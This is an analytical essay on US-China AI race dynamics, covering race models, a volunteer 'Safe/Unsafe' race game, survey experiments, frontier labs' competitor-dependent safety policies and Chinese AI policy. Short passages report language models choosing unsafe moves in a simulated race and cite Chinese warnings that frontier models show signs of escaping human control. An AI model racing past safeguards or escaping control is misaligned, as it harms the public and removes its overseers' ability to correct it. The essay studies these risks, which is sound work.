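At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms, each of which develops AI until it decides to stop permanently. The danger lasts as long as either firm continues, but a firm that stops keeps earning money from what it has built.

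Suppose the danger of racing eventually outweighs the gain from continuing. If each firm knows the other is rational and sees at once when it stops, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops then can count on its rival to see this and stop too. If firms learn of each other's decisions only after a delay, the first to stop loses ground while the danger continues. Each firm would then rather stop second, and if the delay is long enough, both may race until a disaster occurs.

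The paper then assumes that each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop under any circumstances. The table applies the paper's formulas to its main example. One column gives the delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped, as a multiple of the average time to a disaster if the race continues. The others give the probability a firm must assign to its rival being rational.

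| Average delay | Always race | Can stop together or race forever | Racing forever is unlikely or avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | below 7% | 7–30% | above 30% |
| 2 times | below 9% | 9–17% | above 17% |
| 1.25 times | below 11% | 11–13% | above 13% |
| 0.5 times | below 8% | – | above 8% |

When each firm has little confidence that its rival is rational, a firm that stops will probably do so alone, so nobody stops. At intermediate levels of confidence, two rational firms will stop together if each expects the other to, but neither will go first. When confidence is high, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival otherwise seems likely to continue. If the delay is twice the average time to a disaster and each firm thinks it 50% likely that its rival is rational, two rational firms have at most a 4% chance of racing forever.

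In this example, the middle of the three zones exists only if news of a stop takes longer to arrive, on average, than a disaster takes to happen. A delay that long seems unlikely when a large laboratory halts completely, but it could take years to establish that a foreign government has no secret project.

Quicker news of a rival's actions can also do harm. A firm loses less by stopping first, because a rational rival soon responds, but it also loses less by racing until its rival has proved that it stopped. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Stopping together then works only if the news takes more than about 2.3 times the average time to a disaster to arrive. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 times that average, both firms always race. Below about 0.56 times, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

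These levels of confidence are so low because a mutual stop in the example is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. Suppose instead that the danger is 40% lower and firms discount the future three times as heavily. At a delay of 0.6 times the average time to a disaster, the confidence needed to escape an endless race then rises from about 8% to 58%. Persuading a firm that its rival is only 40% likely to be rational, instead of 60%, would make no difference in the first case but could prevent that escape in the second.

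Misplaced trust is harmful too. In the main example, a firm that stops while its rival never does ends up with 37% less than if it had kept racing. The danger also continues, because it depends only on the firm still developing.

### Hostile rivals and implacable ones

Stafford and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues, and *The Manhattan Trap* all model states. The two papers by Fudenberg and Koh model firms and apply their results to countries only in a footnote each. One footnote says the results "might also apply" to competition between the United States and China, and the other makes a similar remark about nation states.

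Extending these models from firms to governments is plausible but uncertain. A firm in these models wants profit, while a government may care more about its security or its next election. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats a country as a single rational actor, though American leaders who face an election every four years may put short-term gains first. A government may also be able to force a laboratory to stop, which a rival firm cannot do.

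If the models do carry over, talk of "beating China" can increase the danger in two ways. A politician who says that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe for America raises enmity, which makes a laggard more willing to gamble. Saying that Beijing would never slow down, whatever Washington did, makes people less likely to believe that both sides could stop. Politicians often make both claims in the same speech, but one does not imply the other. During the Cold War, for example, American leaders regarded the Soviet Union as a bitter enemy and still relied on Soviet leaders' wish to avoid destruction in a nuclear war.

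The claim that a rival would never stop can also contribute to a security dilemma. If Chinese leaders hear it often enough, they may reasonably conclude that Americans do not intend to stop either, which would make racing their best response. But the claim could be accurate, in which case a government that stopped because it believed otherwise would lose ground to its rival.

A race between two countries is in one respect easier to end than a race among many, because each side has to trust only one other. If each rival is independently 80% likely to be willing to stop, there is only a 41% chance that four rivals will all be willing. But the two-country advantage depends on each government being able to stop all the developers in its own country, including those racing each other.

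## What experiments and company conduct show

Race models assume that competitors work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Real people may not, and no formula can show whether a developer takes more risks because it believes its rival is Chinese. Researchers have tested parts of this with games and surveys. AI companies have also stated in their safety policies what they may do if a rival is less careful.

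### A race between pairs of players

In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a study of paid volunteers who played an online game in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company racing the other's for "technological supremacy". In every round both players chose at the same time between a Safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took them 1.5. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

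Unsafe moves also paid more in each round. If both players chose Safe, each got 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. Whoever had gone furthest at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk rose in proportion to the winner's share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

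Under these rules, a player could gain a lot from a small shortcut. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe will tie and earn 59 units. Playing Unsafe once is enough to win, because the slightest lead takes the whole prize, as in the 2013 race model. That single move brings average earnings to about 103 units if the maximum risk is 60%, and 99 if it is 90%. Playing Unsafe in all nine rounds earns an average of only 49 units at the lower risk and 12 at the higher.

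Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting data, so they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand with a separate bet for real money, to affect their choices. But players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their willingness to gamble did not predict their choices.

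Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. This may mean that people do respond to risk when it is low enough. However, the researchers added this group later, and its makeup was different. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and taste for gambling.

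### The rival's last move

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Their fullest regression covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players across all three groups. The table uses its results and adds coefficients together where several apply. For example, a coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of an Unsafe move by 2.718^0.607, or 1.83, which raises a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%.

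| What changes | Coefficient | Chance of an Unsafe move, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rival last played Unsafe instead of Safe (own last move Safe) | +0.607 | 65% |
| Rival last played Unsafe instead of Safe (own last move Unsafe) | +1.007 | 73% |
| One step further ahead (both last played Safe) | −0.296 | 43% |
| One step further ahead (own last move Unsafe, rival's Safe) | +0.170 | 54% |
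| One step further ahead (both last played Unsafe) | +0.205 | 55% |
| Own first move was Unsafe instead of Safe | +0.217 | 55% |

The rival's last move has the strongest association with a player's next one (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). The evidence for this link is weaker in the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.057).

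The evidence about falling behind is much weaker, although the paper's title emphasises it. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often only if both players had just played Safe, and even then the result is barely significant (p = 0.048). It is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. Among players whose own last move was Unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. A simpler regression that averages over these situations shows no clear link between being ahead and playing Unsafe.

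Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that led to it. The experiment therefore only slightly supports the idea in Stafford and colleagues' model that a competitor who is behind will gamble to avoid losing. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these associations as causal, because each move depends on everything that has happened earlier in the race.

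If people do copy a careless rival, their beliefs about the rival matter a great deal. Players in the experiment could see each other's moves, but a frontier developer usually has to guess how careful its competitors are. Talk of reckless Chinese laboratories could affect that guess, though the experiment did not test whether it does.

### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game in pairs. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time, and Google's Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83%. People chose it 56% of the time.

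Two of the models also played in larger groups, where adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16% of its moves with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. GPT-5.4-nano had chosen Unsafe only about 55% of the time in pairs, but the third competitor may not explain the gap, because Pham and colleagues did not match the runs in pairs to the runs in groups.

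Group size also changes the payoffs. Under the game's formula, when all players choose Safe, each earns 1 unit per round in a pair, a third of a unit in a group of three and nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.2 units in a group of five. A model that played Unsafe more often in a larger group might be responding to these payoffs rather than to the number of rivals.

It is also doubtful whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, 685 questions. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time. But it worked out the current state of the race from earlier moves only 37% of the time, and the expected payoff of a choice only 17% of the time. The audit covered only this model, and larger ones may do better.

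Another test with the Qwen model examined framing more directly. The researchers told it eight stories about the same game and replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. When P stood for Safe, six of the stories led to different play from a neutral description, by as much as 34 percentage points, but none did when Q stood for Safe. A real effect of the story should not depend on which letter stands for Safe, so the differences probably reflect confusion. In a related test, the model updated the state of the race correctly only 12.5% of the time.

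Simple instructions had a much larger effect. The researchers gave some models a description of how much risk their company's executive liked to take. The boldest description increased Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points compared with the most cautious one, depending on the model. The wording of the instructions is therefore likely to determine much of the result when language models are used to simulate how governments would react to "beating China".

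### What the games leave out

In these games, a setback costs the winner its earnings and harms nobody else, whereas in most race models a catastrophe hurts every competitor. A player who expects to lose the game therefore loses nothing by being reckless, while a laboratory that expects to lose a real race may still want everyone to be careful. The prospect of a shared catastrophe might make players more cautious, or it might persuade them that their own caution is pointless because a rival is already careless.

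A volunteer with two minutes to decide and a few pounds at stake is also a poor substitute for a company. Frontier developers have boards, safety staff, investors and regulators, and can talk to their rivals or sign agreements with them.

Every human player read the same story about two companies, which is the largest gap in the evidence for comparing the two-country and many-sided framings. An experiment could fill this gap by telling half of the pairs that both companies are American and the other half that one is American and one is Chinese, with the same payoffs for everyone. Because players in the 2026 experiment differed so much from each other, such a study would need roughly 370 people in each half, more than the whole 2026 analysis covered, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in Unsafe play.

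Role-playing exercises do include governments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which races developed between companies alone, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. Races between companies were especially likely when governments left companies alone and ignored the risks. Players representing the American government tended to focus on competition with China, while those representing laboratories tended to focus on rapid development. The exercises suggest that races between companies and races between states can each start without the other, but they show only what happened in particular sessions and do not isolate the effect of framing.

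### Changing the words in surveys

Several survey experiments have varied the language used to describe AI competition, but they measured opinions, not decisions about safety. The closest to a test of the "beating China" message is a 2018 experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The researchers told 2,000 Americans that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning, then randomly assigned them to four groups, three of which also read a short news article.

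One article quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued for heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Participants then rated two policies: investing more in military AI, even at the risk of a worse arms race, and working hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant losing some American advantages.

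The call to stay ahead of China barely changed people's answers. Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27% but did not significantly raise support for cooperation. This result calls for some caution because it was the only clear effect among six comparisons (three articles and two policies), and Hawking's article contained the same warning but had no clear effect.

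The weak response to the "stay ahead" article does not show that such language is harmless. Even the group given no article had already read about an arms race with China, so nobody in the experiment gave an opinion free of the two-country framing. GovAI's *Appendix C* also shows that people saw little conflict between the two policies, since support for one was almost uncorrelated with support for the other (−0.05).

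Many Americans may also have settled views about China that one more article cannot change. In spring 2025, the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 people how concerned they would be if China became the world leader in AI, and 38% chose the highest score on a 0-to-10 scale. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that this worry comes from people's general view of China. In the terms of the race models, enmity towards China already seems high, whatever people think of AI.

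Talk of competition had a clearer effect in China. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded randomly chosen internet users of the AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, especially men and people with a college education. The reminders also strengthened the belief that data helps Chinese companies compete in AI. Lee and colleagues think nationalism probably explains the effect.

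This is the best experimental evidence that a national rivalry can make people give up a safeguard, in this case their own privacy. It matches the argument American technology companies made to Congress from 2018 on, that strict privacy rules would help China. But a user who hands over data accepts a small personal risk, which is very different from a laboratory skipping a test for dangerous capabilities.

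Hostile language can also change how people see a rival's technology. In a preregistered experiment by Cheng (2026), messages that presented foreign technology as a national threat made people view a foreign AI system less favorably. Cheng also attributed the same model to the respondents' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community, and concluded that people judge AI partly by its geopolitical identity. If officials react the same way, talk of a threat could increase hostility even when the rival's product has not changed.

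Most American voters seem to favour strict AI rules even when a question mentions China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 poll in which a majority of voters, when made to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. Mentioning China may still have raised or lowered support compared with asking about competition in general. Only a survey that randomly assigned the two wordings could show whether it did.

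People in China and the United States, the two leading AI countries, are less keen than others on international rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which respondents in seven countries compared hypothetical sets of regulations. People in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international regulation to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Years of hearing about a two-country race might explain this, but so might the belief that a powerful country can write its own rules. The experiment did not vary how it described the competition.

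### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Frontier developers have published policies that set out which safeguards their models need as the models become more dangerous, and some of these policies now depend on what competitors do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, the company may lower its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, announce the change and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The clause does not specify a country, so it covers American competitors as well as Chinese ones.

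Anthropic went further in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review, and an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company reasons that some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise Anthropic might fall behind, which it thinks would itself be bad for safety.

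Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The competitors are unnamed in both statements and could be OpenAI, Google, a Chinese laboratory or all of these.

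People close to the decision disagree about how much the policy changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who had pushed for the revision points out that earlier versions already allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for having made the commitments seem firmer. A critic replying to the post on LessWrong called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and did not remember any Anthropic employee ever describing the commitment as conditional.

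Another critical post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, interprets the new policy to mean that Anthropic may release a potentially unsafe model if someone else has done so first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still included the appendix on competitors.

These clauses allow a company to act like the players who became less careful after their rival did. They can encourage restraint, since a rival knows that if it is careless, the other company may become less careful too. But if the clauses apply to any frontier developer anywhere, each additional developer makes it more likely that someone will trigger them. Suppose each rival has a 10% chance per year of releasing a dangerous system without good safeguards. The chance that at least one does so in a year is 19% with two rivals and 65% with ten. A Chinese open-weight model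 could be the trigger, even though OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's stated reasons do not mention China.

American politicians, by contrast, routinely name China when they argue against regulation, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* documents. The companies' policies show that a developer can justify weaker promises by citing ordinary competition, without the two-country framing. The framing may still add to the pressure, because a company that worries about "competitors" may worry more if it thinks one of them is an arm of a hostile state.

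### When a rival sets a higher standard

Competition may also have led companies to make more safety commitments. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. No developer wants customers, employees or regulators to see it as more careless than its rivals, so one company's policy can prompt others to write their own. Competition has a similar effect in Tsoy's model of companies competing for customers, but only for harms that fall mainly on the company at fault.

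The order in which companies published their safety policies doesn't prove that one policy caused the next. The British government asked leading developers to publish their policies before its AI summit in November 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. The companies were also responding to the same rapid progress in their own models, so OpenAI might have published its framework even if Anthropic had never written one.

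The same difficulty applies to the promises that companies have weakened. Anthropic (2026) also gave a reason unrelated to rivals when it announced the new policy, saying that it had learned about the old one's "benefits and its shortcomings" in more than two years of use. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* likewise describes competition as only part of the reasoning. A company that found its promise too burdensome to keep would have reason to blame its competitors, whether or not they had influenced the decision. A weaker promise also does not necessarily mean a less safe model, since a developer can do more than its policy requires.

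## Whether China is running the same race

American politicians who speak of a race with China often mean a race to build AGI or superintelligence first. China does compete with the United States in AI, but that competition can take several forms. Ó hÉigeartaigh's talk slides, *AGI* (2019), list separate competitions over researchers, business applications, emerging markets and military uses. Chinese success in one does not show that Beijing is trying to win another.

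### Beijing's plans for AI

The AI+ Initiative, the Chinese government's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI applications through the economy, as the 2015 Internet+ initiative did for the internet. Its most urgent goals are to grow the economy and cope with an ageing population.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI only in a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That wording doesn't commit the government to a method. The Chinese term for AGI also translates as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses.

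The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A short lead in such technologies matters little, because a country that gets electricity six months after its rival can still end up with the better grid. But if the first superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage, a country that gets there six months late could be unable to catch up.

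The government's conduct mostly fits its plans. A state project to build AGI would probably need to pool many of the country's best chips, and Transformer found no concerted move to do so. In an essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. They report that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close. Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

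Neither comparison is conclusive. American companies own their own data centres too, so if a country had to centralise its computing power to count as racing, the United States wouldn't be racing either. Low spending is also a poor measure of ambition, because a follower can spend less by learning from the leader's published work, and export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

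Several of these assessments also share an author. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the research paper behind Transformer's article and the essay with Loke, and Rendall and colleagues cite his work when they conclude that China is not obviously racing, "at any rate in public". But other specialists, including Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Kyle Chan of Brookings, describe Beijing's priorities in much the same way.

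### The ambitions of laboratories and the army

Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the national plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. By November 2026 some Chinese laboratories were also talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

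Chinese scientists disagree about the route to AGI. Andrew Yao, the country's only Turing Award winner, and Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, adds that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money, so it would make little sense for them to bet everything on ever larger models. Their strategy is partly forced by these shortages rather than chosen, so it could change if chips became plentiful.

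The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. Critics of the race story, whose arguments *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reviews, have long said that it exaggerates China's capabilities, but that claim is now harder to defend. The critics' doubts about whether Beijing is aiming for superintelligence have held up better.

Beijing wants to lead in some respects. China's 2017 AI plan called for building the country's "first-mover advantage" in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes an April 2025 speech in which President Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master high-end chips. In the same speech, he warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges".

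The armed forces are interested too. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government predicted that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. But drones that recognise targets and software that speeds up command do not require AGI, and an army can want both without wanting a superintelligence it might fail to control. The two countries are probably in a military AI race of some kind, whether or not they are in a race to AGI.

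There is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies are close competitors and that their government wants to lead in important parts of AI, but little public evidence that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. A secret project could exist, but American officials would need more than China's published plans to conclude that it does.

### Safety policy in late 2026

China has narrow AI rules and has recently moved towards broader ones, although some Americans argue that the United States cannot adopt safety rules because China has none. China still has no national AI law, as Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes, but officials have been working on one since 2023.

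On 3 November the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng announced that the government would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The government also plans transition periods and "sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under supervision, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). These plans concern how companies develop and use AI and do not limit how fast it advances.

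Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that in an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid self-improvement, AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

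The essay does not call for slower development, and some readers see it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy. Its implications for a race are also uncertain, because a government that believes in an intelligence explosion has more reason to be careful but also more reason to fear that a rival will reach one first.

Other documents make it harder to dismiss the essay as an exception. Beijing's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September, added loss of control to its list of risks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported the same month that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers described.

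Until recently, Chinese companies rarely published safety reports. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, of which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including outside tests for the most serious risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking skills of K3.1 Pro before release.

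A few weeks of better reports weaken the claim that nobody in China would respond to American restraint, but they cannot show how these companies would behave under more pressure. Thorbecke also points out that the Communist Party has a selfish reason for caution, because AI that humans cannot control could threaten the party's hold on power.

### How a false belief could become true

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) is the main academic treatment of the difference between a race narrative and an actual race. It assesses the risks of each separately. The narrative can do harm even if China isn't racing. If Congress drops a safety rule for fear of a Chinese AGI project that does not exist, American models still become less safe. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) takes up the distinction and argues that a race makes precautions less likely "whether a mere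 narrative or a harsh reality".

In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's announced goals for global leadership. Ó hÉigeartaigh's later work is more sceptical. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, he writes that the story of a race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date ...", and warns that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

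For that to happen, Chinese leaders would first have to conclude from American talk of a race that the United States was a growing threat, and then respond with policies of their own, such as a national AGI project or weaker safety rules. Americans would then have to take those policies as proof that China had been racing from the start, completing a security dilemma in which the first threat was imaginary.

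The second of the two simple games at the start shows when beliefs alone can have this effect. If A and B are countries, with that game's enmity of 0.4, taking care is worthwhile for either one only if it thinks its rival is at least 58% likely to be careful too.

Suppose the United States and China are each 70% confident that the other will take care, so both do. American speeches then convince Chinese leaders that the chance is only 50%. Cutting corners is now China's best choice, even though only the speeches have changed in the United States. Once Americans notice, cutting corners becomes their best choice too.

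The confidence that a country needs depends on its enmity, e. In this game it is 3.5e/(3 − 1.5e).

| Enmity | Confidence needed that the rival is careful |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% |
| 0.4 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| Above 0.6 | No level is enough |

Hostile rhetoric can therefore lower each side's confidence and also raise the level of confidence it needs. But if enmity is already above 0.6, both countries will cut corners whatever they believe about each other. Talk of a race would then describe the situation accurately without having caused it.

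### How Chinese commentators hear American proposals

There is good evidence that Chinese commentators see American AI policy as hostile. They saw even the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 this way. Amodei's essay also supported tighter chip controls on China, argued that democracies must keep their lead, and proposed bringing China under similar limits on speed.

The state-run newspaper Global Times concluded that American companies wanted to preserve their advantage. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, presents the executives who wanted a slowdown and the politicians who opposed one as part of the same effort to contain China. Ma Jihua, one of the experts quoted, predicted that no company would slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

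A second article, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), added that Anthropic was preparing to go public and buying huge amounts of computing power. It cited David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who had called the proposal "regulatory capture" and so shared the newspaper's view of the companies' motives. China's Foreign Ministry answered Amodei's warnings about Chinese AI by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

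Chinese commentators were not alone in worrying that companies might misuse the warning. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, took Anthropic's concerns seriously but cautioned against using them to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

State media are an uncertain guide to what Chinese leaders think. A newspaper might call a proposal containment because officials see it that way, or because they want foreign readers to reject it. The articles also focus more on chips, markets and technological dominance than on an American attempt to build superintelligence. They show distrust, but not a belief that China must win a race to AGI.

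Some perceptions of threat have firmer grounds. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, Zhou (2026) writes that the United States treats AI as an important tool of national security, and cites foreign reports that American forces used generative AI to choose targets in operations against Iran. China would have reason to pay attention to these developments even if American politicians had never spoken of a race.

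### What Beijing has done in response

Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and China's responses make each other more severe. In 2025 the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to explain an alleged security risk in its chips. Nvidia denied the allegation. UTS (2025), a commentary from an Australian university, predicted that such suspicion would push China harder to make its own chips and software, whether or not the allegation was true.

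On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban exports of AI agents that serve national defence and of the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through online programming interfaces.

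AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links China's draft export controls to competition with Washington. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the commerce ministry described them as routine management of the technology trade, not aimed at any country. Both accounts could be partly right, since China now has valuable technology to protect and years of American controls have provided a model for doing so.

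Export controls can reduce trust and the exchange of research, but they do not make Chinese laboratories skip safety tests. The most direct evidence that the race framing affects safety in China is an account by Samm Sacks of New America, who was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025, just as the White House published its AI Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

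The argument is plausible because Chinese opponents of regulation can cite American policy much as Senator Cruz cites China. Xiao describes a similar effect from Beijing, arguing that talk of a race makes cooperation look like conceding an advantage. But Sacks's account rests on one unnamed person's remark and includes no example of a safeguard that Beijing weakened or dropped.

China does not seem to have retreated from safety in general afterwards. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance, and the new safety framework and the promise of faster legislation followed in 2026. The Chinese advocates did not lose the argument, though the American plan may have made their position harder. Without it, they might have won stricter rules or won them sooner.

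### How Americans read China's response

There is some evidence for the last step, in which Americans treat China's reaction as confirmation. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that after Beijing proposed its controls, the trade specialist Wendy Cutler warned that Washington might soon retaliate with restrictions of its own. Her warning is only a forecast, though, and does not show that the proposal changed anyone's mind about China's aims.

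Americans sometimes see even Chinese support for AI safety as a hostile move. At a 2026 event with two Chinese scientists, Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI, and conservatives attacked him for it. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, the Meta-funded group that campaigned against state AI laws, claimed that Chinese propaganda was meant to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

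These reactions closely resemble the Global Times' response to Amodei. In each country, people dismissed a call for caution from the other side as a trick to slow them down. This makes a race harder to end, because an offer of restraint can build trust only if the rival believes it could be sincere.

The cycle is not automatic. The Trump administration has loosened some chip controls, for example by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, even while it talks of dominance. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing. The two governments also agreed in September 2026 to begin a dialogue on AI.

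### Causes inside China

Much of the Chinese policy that looks like a response to American rhetoric about a race predates that rhetoric. China set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, and in 2015 it launched Made in China 2025, a programme to reduce dependence on foreign technology. American talk of a race began as a reaction to China's 2017 AI plan.

China also has strong domestic reasons for wanting AI. It is trying to move away from an economy based on cheap exports, and automation could help as its workforce shrinks. In 2024 the Party leadership adopted a broad reform programme that included overcoming technological "chokepoints", meaning foreign goods that China cannot easily replace. Beijing would probably support chips and AI even if every American politician described AI competition as a contest among companies.

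But foreign pressure can strengthen a policy that began for domestic reasons. The American controls of 2022 made depending on foreign chips more worrying for China, which gave it a further reason to pursue a programme that was already eight years old. That reason came from the trade restriction itself, and China would have had it even if Washington had justified the restriction without mentioning a race.

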